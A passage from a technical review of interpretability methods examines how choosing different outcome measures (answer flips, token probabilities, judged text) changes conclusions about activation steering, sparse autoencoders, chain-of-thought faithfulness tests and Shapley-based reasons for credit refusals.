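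The generated text can mislead too. In another example, the prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Steering was meant to make the model short-sighted, but the model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait. The next-token probabilities tell a different story:

| Next token | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
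| latter | 0.307 | 0.39 |
| option | 0.387 | 0.03 |
| immediate | below the top ten | 0.39 |
| shorter | below the top ten | 0.10 |
| short | below the top ten | 0.06 |

The three short-sighted words have a combined probability of 0.55 after steering, so random sampling would pick one of them more than half the time. A tester who read only the one continuation would have missed this, and one who measured only the probability of "latter" would have concluded that steering made the model more patient. The logit difference between "immediate" and "latter" shows the effect more clearly, because it rose from below −4 to about 0.

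These are single examples, so they show that the outcomes can disagree but not how often. Pres and colleagues also ran a larger test. For each behaviour, they used 50 open-ended prompts, each with two continuations, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing the opposite. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation, after rescaling, and reported the results separately for desired and opposite continuations.

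This separation matters for short-sightedness. Among the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, steering lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the undesired ones by 0.05, but also that of the desired ones by 0.02. The difference alone would have shown a gain of 0.03. But GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, so even this test doesn't measure what the steered model would write itself.

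### An earlier warning from model editing

Researchers had already found that a large effect in one kind of test may not predict success in another. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing, a form of activation patching, shows where to edit a fact in a language model. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly.

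As in the noise tests on GPT-2 XL, they patched clean activations into a noisy run. The tracing effect is the fraction of the right answer's lost probability that this recovers. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and scored the edit as

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects.

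Tracing effects did not predict edit scores. In layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

One problem is that nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

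The tracing and editing tests both measured probabilities, so a change of outcome scale can't explain the weak relationship between their results. The interventions do differ, since tracing restores an activation during one run and editing permanently changes weights. Tracing was most informative when the editing task also used noisy prompts, but even then the choice of layer predicted editing success far better.

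### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench compares methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. In the detection task, each method scores texts for the presence of a concept. Detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the steering task, the judge rates each response for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

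The table shows the average scores of the nine methods with results on both tasks, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (3) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (8) |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (2) |
| Prompting | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (1) |
| SAE-A | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (5) |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 (6) | 0.026 (9) |
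| LAT | 0.712 (7) | 0.127 (6) |
| SAE | 0.695 (8) | 0.165 (4) |
| PCA | 0.652 (9) | 0.105 (7) |

ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both tasks. LAT and PCA find the directions along which the activations vary most. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.33. The top three detection scores are statistically tied, but the linear probe's fall from that group to eighth place is too large for ties to explain.

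The two SAE rows make a cleaner comparison. The plain SAE uses the feature whose label supplied the concept, while SAE-A uses labelled examples to choose the feature that best detects the concept. Choosing the feature this way raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

The task changes along with the outcome here, so none of this is an outcome swap. Detection only reads the model's activations, without intervening on them. The probe could have done badly on steering even if the tester had measured token logits instead of having the text judged.

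Some evidence about token scores comes from the supervised steering vector, which is trained to maximise the probability of example responses that contain the concept, yet came last on judged steering. ReFT-r1 is also trained on the probability of those responses and did much better. The difference may come from how Wu and colleagues applied the vectors. They multiplied each one by a new steering strength, although the supervised vector had been trained at a fixed strength.

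Two judged outcomes can also rank the same responses differently. Suppose one method's response gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0, and another's gets 1, 1 and 1. The first has the higher ordinary average (1.33 against 1), but the second scores higher on AxBench, which uses the harmonic mean, because the first's zero rating makes its harmonic mean 0.

Newer work has improved the SAE results without changing the test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA, a common form of finetuning that averaged 0.615 in the original AxBench results, when labelled data guides the selection and labelling of features. So the low SAE scores were at least partly due to choosing the wrong features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations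 correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering.

### Loss and usefulness in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven types of SAE on eight measures, and found that the type with the best next-token loss was often not the best elsewhere. They ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and computed

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

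where H is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these were 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the SAE would recover 96 per cent.

When fewer than 100 features were active at a time, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. But Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on several measures of whether features match concepts and keep them separate. Similarly, Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-anneal SAEs but were more prone to a fault called feature absorption.

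Feature absorption shows that an SAE can have a low loss and still contain a bad feature. An SAE might have a feature for words that start with S, but leave it inactive on a few such words because more specific features already cover them. The reconstruction is still good, so the loss hardly changes. But ablating the "starts with S" feature will leave the information intact on those words.

The measures in this comparison also differ in more than their outcomes. Loss recovered replaces the whole activation, while other measures ablate or swap a few features, and some don't intervene at all. Two of the measures where Matryoshka SAEs did well score a separate classifier after ablation, without running the language model on the changed activation. RAVEL allows a closer comparison because it measures the model's answers, though its intervention still differs from the loss test's. It changes selected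 features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL too.

The ranking also depended on the number of active features and the size of the language model. With 100 to 500 features active, most SAE types recovered similar amounts of loss. On a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing unwanted associations from a classifier.

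### Counting matching answers

MIB's track for internal features, unlike its circuit track, mostly measures how often the model gives an expected answer. Mueller and colleagues start with a hypothesis about an intermediate step, such as carrying a one in addition. The model computes 17 + 25, and the tester replaces the features thought to represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

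They compared several ways of choosing the features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions by training them to produce the expected answers. The other methods either select from the activation's original dimensions, principal components or SAE features, or replace the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of expected answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

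| Features | Multiple choice: answer letter | Addition: carry | Cities: country |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Original dimensions | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Whole activation | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the best average across layers on all three tasks, but on multiple choice the best-layer scores are nearly equal. On a smaller Gemma model, replacing the whole activation beat DAS in the best layer (100 against 97) but had a far lower average (61 against 95). Both comparisons use the same outcome variable, so the reversal comes from averaging across layers.

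In the John-and-Mary task, unlike the others in this track, the hypothesis predicts a logit difference, and the score is the mean squared error. DAS again did best, with errors of 2.20 and 2.08 for the two variables tested, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole attention heads. This suggests that DAS's lead doesn't depend on scoring by counting answers, but the task and the model changed too.

The two scores could disagree if someone computed both from the same runs. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a logit difference of −3 on two inputs, where a negative value means the second name has the higher logit. Method A produces −0.1 on both, and method B produces −3 and 0.1. A gives the expected name both times and B only once. But B matches the predicted logit differences better, with a mean squared error of 4.8 compared with A's 8.4.

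Two newer extensions of DAS have beaten it on answer counts. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), they averaged 70 per cent on the country task with the same Llama model, compared with 58 for DAS. Nobody entered the John-and-Mary task, so it is unclear whether the extensions would also beat DAS on logit error. The organisers warn that very flexible methods may learn a variable that the language model doesn't use. A high rate of expected answers is therefore weaker evidence when the method is more flexible.

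### Fluency loss and judge errors

Judged text is closest to what users see, but its scores reflect both a feature's effect and general damage to the model. In AxBench, stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier of the two layers, the concept rating also rose and then fell as steering got stronger. A method that finds the right direction can therefore score badly because the tester steered too strongly. Wu and colleagues address this by trying 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and testing the best one on the other half. However, the same judge scores both halves, so this doesn't protect against choosing a strength that scores well because of the judge's mistakes.

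Moderate steering may do little damage to the text. *Where to Steer* (2026) tests a method that chooses which layer to steer for each input. GPT-5.5 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence. Every average was above 4.5, with no substantial difference between steered and unsteered text. The test covered only one steering strength.

Judged scores can also be hard to reproduce. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test without filtering features, their SAE scores were well above the original 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the gap, which is large enough to affect rankings. In layer 31, the original SAE score was slightly below the 0.158 for difference in means, while the repeated score was more than twice that.

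Random errors by a judge make methods look more alike, but they don't change the order on average if the error rates are the same for every method. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a concept in a fraction f of the texts that lack it, and misses it in a fraction m of the texts that have it. If the true rate is t, the expected measured rate is

f + (1 − f − m)t

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, true rates of 60 and 50 per cent are measured as 52 and 45 per cent. But suppose the second method tends to repeat a keyword, and this fools the judge more often, raising f to 0.3 for that method alone. Its measured rate is 55 per cent, higher than the better method's. More texts wouldn't fix this, but human ratings of a sample from each method could reveal it.

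*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering on sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 828 responses without knowing how they had been steered. There were 276 sets of three, each with one response steered away from the behaviour, one unsteered and one steered towards it. The researchers regenerated any response that reached the length limit, using a higher limit, and kept only complete sets. This may have removed some of the worst failures, such as endless repetition. The same intervention changed sycophancy more on questions about language processing than on political questions, so results from one subject may not predict what a steered model writes about another.

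## How faithful do written explanations look under answer flips and probability shifts?

A well-known flip test and its probability-based successor rank written explanations differently, mainly because the newer test also checks whether explanations leave out words that made no difference. Flips and probability shifts give similar average results over thousands of examples when the rest of the test is the same. Probabilities matter more for judging a single explanation, because most interventions don't change the answer.

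### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the inserted-word test described earlier, in which a faithful explanation should mention any inserted word that changed the answer. It is a flip test because it ignores insertions that leave the answer unchanged.

They chose the words either at random or with a trained editor. Among the words that changed the answer, explanations left out a larger share of the random ones than of the editor's. But the editor found many more words that changed the answer, so it exposed unfaithful explanations for a larger share of all inputs. The four types of model they tested scored similarly, with no consistent ranking.

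Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, raise two objections to this test. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since the explanation will then always include the inserted word. The test also does not account for how much the word changes the probability, so a shift from 49 to 51 per cent can count while one from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

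Two of their examples from Llama 2 70B show the second problem. When the model had to pick which of two sentences violates common sense, inserting "Grey" before "cars" lowered the probability of its original answer from 91.3 to 49.6 per cent, and the answer changed. In a five-option question about where to find a business restaurant, inserting "halal" lowered the probability of the original answer from 84.6 to 41.9 per cent, but the answer stayed the same because the other four options shared the remaining probability. Only "Grey" counts as having an effect under the flip test, although the two shifts were almost equal.

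Siegel and colleagues replace the flip with the total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves between answers:

shift = ½ Σ |p(k) − p′(k)|, where the sum runs over all answers k.

Their Correlational Counterfactual Test then computes the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is either present or absent, the correlation equals

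[(mean shift of mentioned words − mean shift of unmentioned words) / standard deviation of all shifts] × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned)

It is positive if explanations tend to mention the words that mattered more, and its maximum is 1.

Here are four invented insertions for a task with two possible answers. One model repeats its whole input, and the other mentions only words that shifted the probabilities a lot.

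| Probability of original answer | Shift | Answer flips? | Repeating model mentions word? | Selective model mentions word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.15 | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.04 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.99 → 0.53 | 0.46 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.02 | no | yes | no |

The repeating model scores 100 per cent on the flip test, and the selective model scores 50 per cent. The selective model scores 0.93 on the correlational test. The repeating model's correlation is undefined because it has no unmentioned words to compare with. If it occasionally left out a word at random, its expected correlation over many insertions would be about zero.

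Some researchers still use the flip test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares ways of generating explanations by how often the explanations leave out an inserted word that changed the answer. A method could do well on this measure just by producing longer explanations.

### How the rankings changed

Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three sizes of Llama 2. Each model gave its answer either before or after its explanation. The datasets were e-SNLI (how two sentences relate), ECQA (five-option common-sense questions) and ComVE (which of two sentences violates common sense). "Missing" is the percentage of answer-changing words that the explanation left out, so lower is better. For the correlation, higher is better.

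| Model and order | e-SNLI, missing | e-SNLI, correlation | ECQA, missing | ECQA, correlation | ComVE, missing | ComVE, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer first | 32.5 | 0.245 | 30.4 | 0.047 | 81.3 | 0.040 |
| 7B, explanation first | 43.5 | 0.141 | 31.7 | 0.065 | 78.7 | 0.125 |
| 13B, answer first | 39.4 | 0.227 | 28.6 | 0.055 | 82.0 | 0.036 |
| 13B, explanation first | 45.5 | 0.189 | 30.2 | 0.036 | 78.4 | 0.201 |
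| 70B, answer first | 29.3 | 0.411 | 24.1 | 0.083 | 70.0 | 0.172 |
| 70B, explanation first | 37.2 | 0.304 | 28.8 | 0.038 | 69.2 | 0.238 |

The comparison between datasets changes the most. On the flip test, every model looks most faithful on ECQA. But the correlations there are close to zero, because ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question, including words that made no difference.

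The choice of test matters less for comparing models. In each dataset, the same version of the 70B model ranks first on both tests. Across all six rows, the rank correlation between the tests is 0.89 on e-SNLI and 0.94 on ComVE, but only 0.26 on ECQA. There, the 7B model that explains first rises from last place to second. The individual ECQA correlations all fall between 0.036 and 0.083, so much of that reordering could be noise.

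Siegel and colleagues also measured the shift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence. This changed most scores very little and left the same winner on each dataset. Replacing the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation had more effect and changed the winner on ECQA and ComVE. Most insertions barely shift the probabilities, and a rank correlation gives the order of these tiny shifts as much weight as that of the large ones.

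### Was it the probabilities or the correlation?

Unlike the flip test, the correlational test measures probabilities and also checks how often explanations mention words that didn't matter. In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by adding a third test, which correlates mentions with flips instead of probability shifts. The two correlational tests use the same insertions, explanations and model runs, so comparing them is an outcome swap.

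The follow-up covered 75 models, with 20,000 insertions for each of the same three datasets. Across all combinations of dataset, model and prompt where token probabilities were available, the correlation with flips explained 92 per cent of the variance in the correlation with probability shifts, while the original flip test explained only 9 per cent. So most of the disagreement came from ignoring the words that didn't matter rather than from using flips.

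The two correlations can differ sharply in principle. In the invented example, the selective model's correlation is 0.93 with probability shifts. Its correlation with flips is 0 because it mentions one of the two words that flipped the answer and one of the two that didn't. But that example has a tiny shift that flips the answer and a large one that doesn't, and Siegel and colleagues found that such cases were rare.

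They considered whether the agreement could be a side effect of instruction tuning, which often pushes a model's probabilities close to 0 or 1, but the agreement held equally well for models without instruction tuning. The result may still depend on the inserted words, which were random and filtered for naturalness. Words chosen to cause moderate probability shifts could produce more disagreement.

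If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting a second one changes neither the answer nor the probabilities much, even if the model uses it, so both outcomes can miss its influence. Both also rely on a check for mentions that matches only the inserted word or a form of it. This check misses synonyms and would accept an explanation that called the word irrelevant.

### Long and short explanations

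Correlation has a weakness of its own, which affects flips and probability shifts alike. Few random words change the answer, so an explanation that mentions many words pays a heavy penalty for the harmless ones. Let T be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others. The correlation with flips is then

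√k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)]

On ComVE, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed the answer of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Suppose that short explanations mention 30 per cent of the inserted words that change the answer and 5 per cent of the others, while long explanations mention 80 and 40 per cent. At ComVE's flip rate, the short explanations score 0.13 and the long ones 0.10. If half of the insertions changed the answer, the short explanations would score 0.33 and the long ones 0.41, even though the rates at which each mentions the words would be the same as before.

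The follow-up therefore proposes a score that doesn't depend on how common flips are. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths, plots T against F for each length, and takes the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means mentions carry no information about which words mattered, and an area of 1 is perfect. This score uses only flips, so Siegel and colleagues could also apply it to commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and models with higher task accuracy did better on all the measures.

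### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This checks whether the answer depends on the written text, whereas the insertion test checks whether the text mentions what influenced the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), an influential early study, changed the written reasoning in four ways: cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing the text with dots, or paraphrasing it. If the answer stayed the same after one of the first three changes, that counted as evidence of unfaithfulness. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning, so in that test a changed answer counted against the explanation. All four tests originally measured whether the answer flipped.

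Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests based only on inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing the input shifts the output, the tester has learned something true about how the model reached its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to corrupting the text. After a tester deletes a fact from the written reasoning, the model may still have it stored and can use it anyway. They therefore try to remove the fact from the model itself.

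### Unlearning one step at a time

Tutek and colleagues split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they adjust some of the model's weights to make its content words less likely, while keeping its predictions on other sentences close to the original. They then ask the altered model the question again, without letting it write any reasoning. They use two outcomes:

- **Hard score:** the reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.
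- **Soft score:** each step gets the fall in the original answer's probability when the model unlearns that step.

They tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets, using only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. Unlearning changed the answer more often than adding a mistake in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions from ARC-Challenge, for example, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6 per cent of the chains of thought, and adding a mistake for 16.2 per cent. Both figures count answer flips, so the difference comes from the intervention.

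The hard score depends on the number of steps in a chain, because a chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, 19 per cent of four-step chains and 34 per cent of eight-step chains would pass. In the Llama example, unlearning changed the answer for only 19.8 per cent of individual steps, half the figure for whole chains.

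Like any measure based on label flips, the hard score also depends on the model's initial confidence. With more than two options, the step with the largest soft score may not change the answer.

Tutek and colleagues use the hard score to judge whole chains of thought and the soft score to find the most important steps, so they don't test whether the two scores would rank models differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the hard score to re-examine chains that another test had classified as unfaithful.

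The share of chains that pass depends heavily on the strength of the unlearning. In trials with 30 ARC-Challenge questions, the Llama model's share rose from 13.3 per cent with weak unlearning to 46.7 and then 70.0 per cent with stronger settings. Across models and datasets, the hard score had a correlation of about 0.93 with how much less likely the unlearned step became, which Tutek and colleagues take as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more general damage: the model kept only 81.2 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions at the strongest of these settings, compared with 97.6 per cent at the middle one. To limit this damage in the main experiment, Tutek and colleagues chose settings that preserved about 95 per cent or more of those answers.

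The altered models also wrote new reasoning in cases where the answer had changed both with and without reasoning. A language model judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer from the original in 67 to 94 per cent of these cases, which suggests that unlearning often changed more than the letter chosen.

### Explanations of known faithfulness

None of these experiments shows which outcome better identifies faithful explanations, because nobody knows in advance which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, address this by editing a model so that one copy treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good test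 run on the first copy should score it above the explanation that calls her a lawyer.

They build such pairs for four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogies:** for example, completing "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". Both copies can answer "France" because Paris is a French city, but only one believes that Paris is the capital.
- **Counting:** for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. One copy has the usual beliefs, and the other treats the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture, so both answer two.
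- **Multi-step reasoning:** 200 questions such as whether one person has more children than another, where the copies disagree about a number but reach the same answer.

In the main experiment, they edit a copy by putting the new facts in its prompt and write the explanations to match the edits. They then measure diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues introduced for attributions. Here it is the share of pairs in which a test scores the faithful explanation higher. Ties get half credit, so guessing scores 0.5.

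They make another outcome swap on Lanham and colleagues' four tests, comparing the original flip score with the fall in the probability of the model's top answer (or 1 minus that fall, for paraphrasing). The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with flip scores first and probability scores second.

| Change to the reasoning | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
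|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting it short | 0.496, 0.756 | 0.501, 0.534 | 0.488, 0.566 | 0.488, 0.468 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.500, 0.828 | 0.500, 0.561 | 0.444, 0.630 | 0.495, 0.682 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493, 0.534 | 0.530, 0.590 | 0.517, 0.614 | 0.485, 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.571, 0.556 | 0.501, 0.535 | 0.531, 0.425 | 0.510, 0.448 |

Probability shifts do better than answer flips in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involve paraphrasing. The choice of outcome variable also changes which test looks best. On fact-checking, paraphrasing ranks first when the outcome is answer flips, but replacing the reasoning with dots ranks first when it is probability shifts.

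Ties probably explain many of the flip scores near 0.5, just as they lowered the diagnosticity of the top-token flip for text attributions. If 95 per cent of pairs tied because neither corruption changed the answer, the flip test's diagnosticity would be only 0.525 even if it got every other pair right.

This also reconciles the result with the follow-up to the insertion test. Zaman and Srivastava use a test to choose between two explanations of one answer, where a tie provides no information. Siegel and colleagues compare scores computed over thousands of insertions, where even rare flips add up, though they too consider probabilities useful for individual examples. Zaman and Srivastava's method can't evaluate the insertion test, because that test requires the model to write a new explanation after each insertion.

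### Noise, model choice and model-written explanations

A continuous score breaks ties, but it can do so using differences unrelated to faithfulness. If corrupting two explanations leaves probabilities of 0.970 and 0.969, the difference may only reflect how the model responds to odd-looking text, yet it determines which explanation ranks as more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this in the test that replaces reasoning with dots. The standard version substitutes three dots for every character, which produces a very long, unnatural string. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots improved diagnosticity on every task except counting, where it stayed about the same.

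The direction of the change matters too. Some researchers count only a fall in the top answer's probability as evidence of faithfulness, and report that ignoring direction would have changed their results significantly. Total variation distance ignores direction, which suits the insertion test because an influential word can strengthen or weaken an answer.

Results also vary between models. On counting, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.630 for Qwen and 0.843 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The tests weren't consistently more reliable with larger models. On fact-checking, the same test scored 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 for instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

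The quality of the pairs depends on the edits used to make them. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often an edited copy of the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened nearly always on fact-checking but less than half the time on analogies, so they call the main analogy results unreliable.

Explanations that the model wrote itself gave weaker results than explanations written to match the edits, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. For Qwen on fact-checking, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.828 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing. On analogies and counting, the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits, so the ones treated as faithful may not have been. The comparison between flips and probabilities used only the explanations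 written to match the edits, so it is unclear how large the advantage of probabilities would be for explanations that models write themselves.

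## Is one outcome right, or does it depend on what the explanation claims?

No single outcome is right for every explanation, because people use explanations to make different claims about a model. Stating the claim rules out some outcomes, but it often leaves more than one. The choice can have practical consequences. In one example, the reasons a lender gives a refused loan applicant depend on whether the lender explains the log-odds or the probability of default.

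### Faithfulness needs a claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not fully specified. A faithful explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a tester can only check accuracy against a definite claim, and a list of important words isn't one. The list could mean that the model needed those words to produce its output, or that those words alone were enough. If the words have scores, each score could also be a prediction of how much the output would change if that word changed.

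They divide a faithfulness test into three parts:

- **Comparison:** which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** which responses count in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the tester combines the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness makes one comparison by removing the selected words, and a fall in the score counts in the explanation's favor. Sufficiency also makes one comparison, but keeps only those words, and a score that stays high counts in the explanation's favor. Infidelity averages squared errors over many comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

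They also construct a model that shows how these tests can conflict. It has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features that each attribution ranks highest.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
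|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution performs best on a different test. The first exactly predicts the effect of each single removal, the second identifies the pair that best preserves the score when only that pair is kept, and the third identifies the pair whose removal lowers the score most.

None of these results is a measurement error, which is a problem for attempts to choose the best test by reliability. Chan and colleagues' measure, diagnosticity, assumes that one of two explanations is more faithful before anyone has said what either one claims. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a test can measure something reliably without measuring the right thing.

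These tests are rank-non-equivalent by the earlier definition, which compares tests using a fixed model score. We can adapt the definition to outcome variables by keeping the test fixed and changing the score.

### The score is a separate choice

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse as the outcome, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. The behaviour can be the model's prediction, its loss on the true label, or its loss over a whole dataset. Methods that analyse predictions can use log-odds instead of probability.

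The behaviour being explained can even determine whether a feature counts as helpful. Suppose the film review from the first section, which the classifier labels positive, is really negative. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.844 to 0.491, so the word supports the prediction. But it also lowers the loss on the true label from 3.17 to 1.11, so the word makes the prediction worse.

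*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) reports similar conflicts among log-odds, probability and the final yes-or-no decision. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features. Even for a simple model with two independent features, the choice of outcome could change which feature mattered most and whether a feature raised or lowered the result.

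The disagreement about direction arises because an average probability depends on the spread of the log-odds as well as their mean. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 plus a feature that is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. For someone whose feature is 0, the log-odds equal the population average, so the feature contributes nothing to the log-odds. But that person's probability is 0.881 and the population average is 0.788, so the feature contributes 0.093 to the probability.

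### Why was the loan refused?

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose those reasons at Wells Fargo. They compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant and use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among the factors. A factor's share is the average change in log-odds when it switches from the reference value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the factors could switch. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shares.

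Shanklin and colleagues examine this procedure with an invented applicant. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

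But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues stop at the log-odds. The following calculation adds to their analysis a threshold for refusal, with the applicant 3.5 above it. It also assumes that the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 20 per cent, and computes the Shapley values for three scores. For the decision, refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0.

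| | Short history | High credit use | Missed payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from threshold after correcting this factor alone | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| New decision | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Shapley value, log-odds | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value, probability | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| Shapley value, decision | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

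Correcting either interacting factor alone reverses the decision, but correcting just one of the factors named in the notice does not. Even with the same applicant, reference and method, the notice would name credit history and credit use if it explained the probability or the decision. This is the adapted version of rank-non-equivalence, in which the same test ranks the notices in opposite orders when only the score changes.

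With two classes and one input, log-odds and probability must agree on which single correction has the largest effect, and they do here. They disagree on the Shapley values because those values average over many combinations of factors.

Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale, where the model is likely to be simpler. They note that their arguments also work with probability, but the choice of scale can change which reasons the lender gives the applicant, and the modeller's convenience is a weak basis for that choice.

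The Shapley values add up exactly to the difference in log-odds, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this only shows that they account for the chosen comparison.

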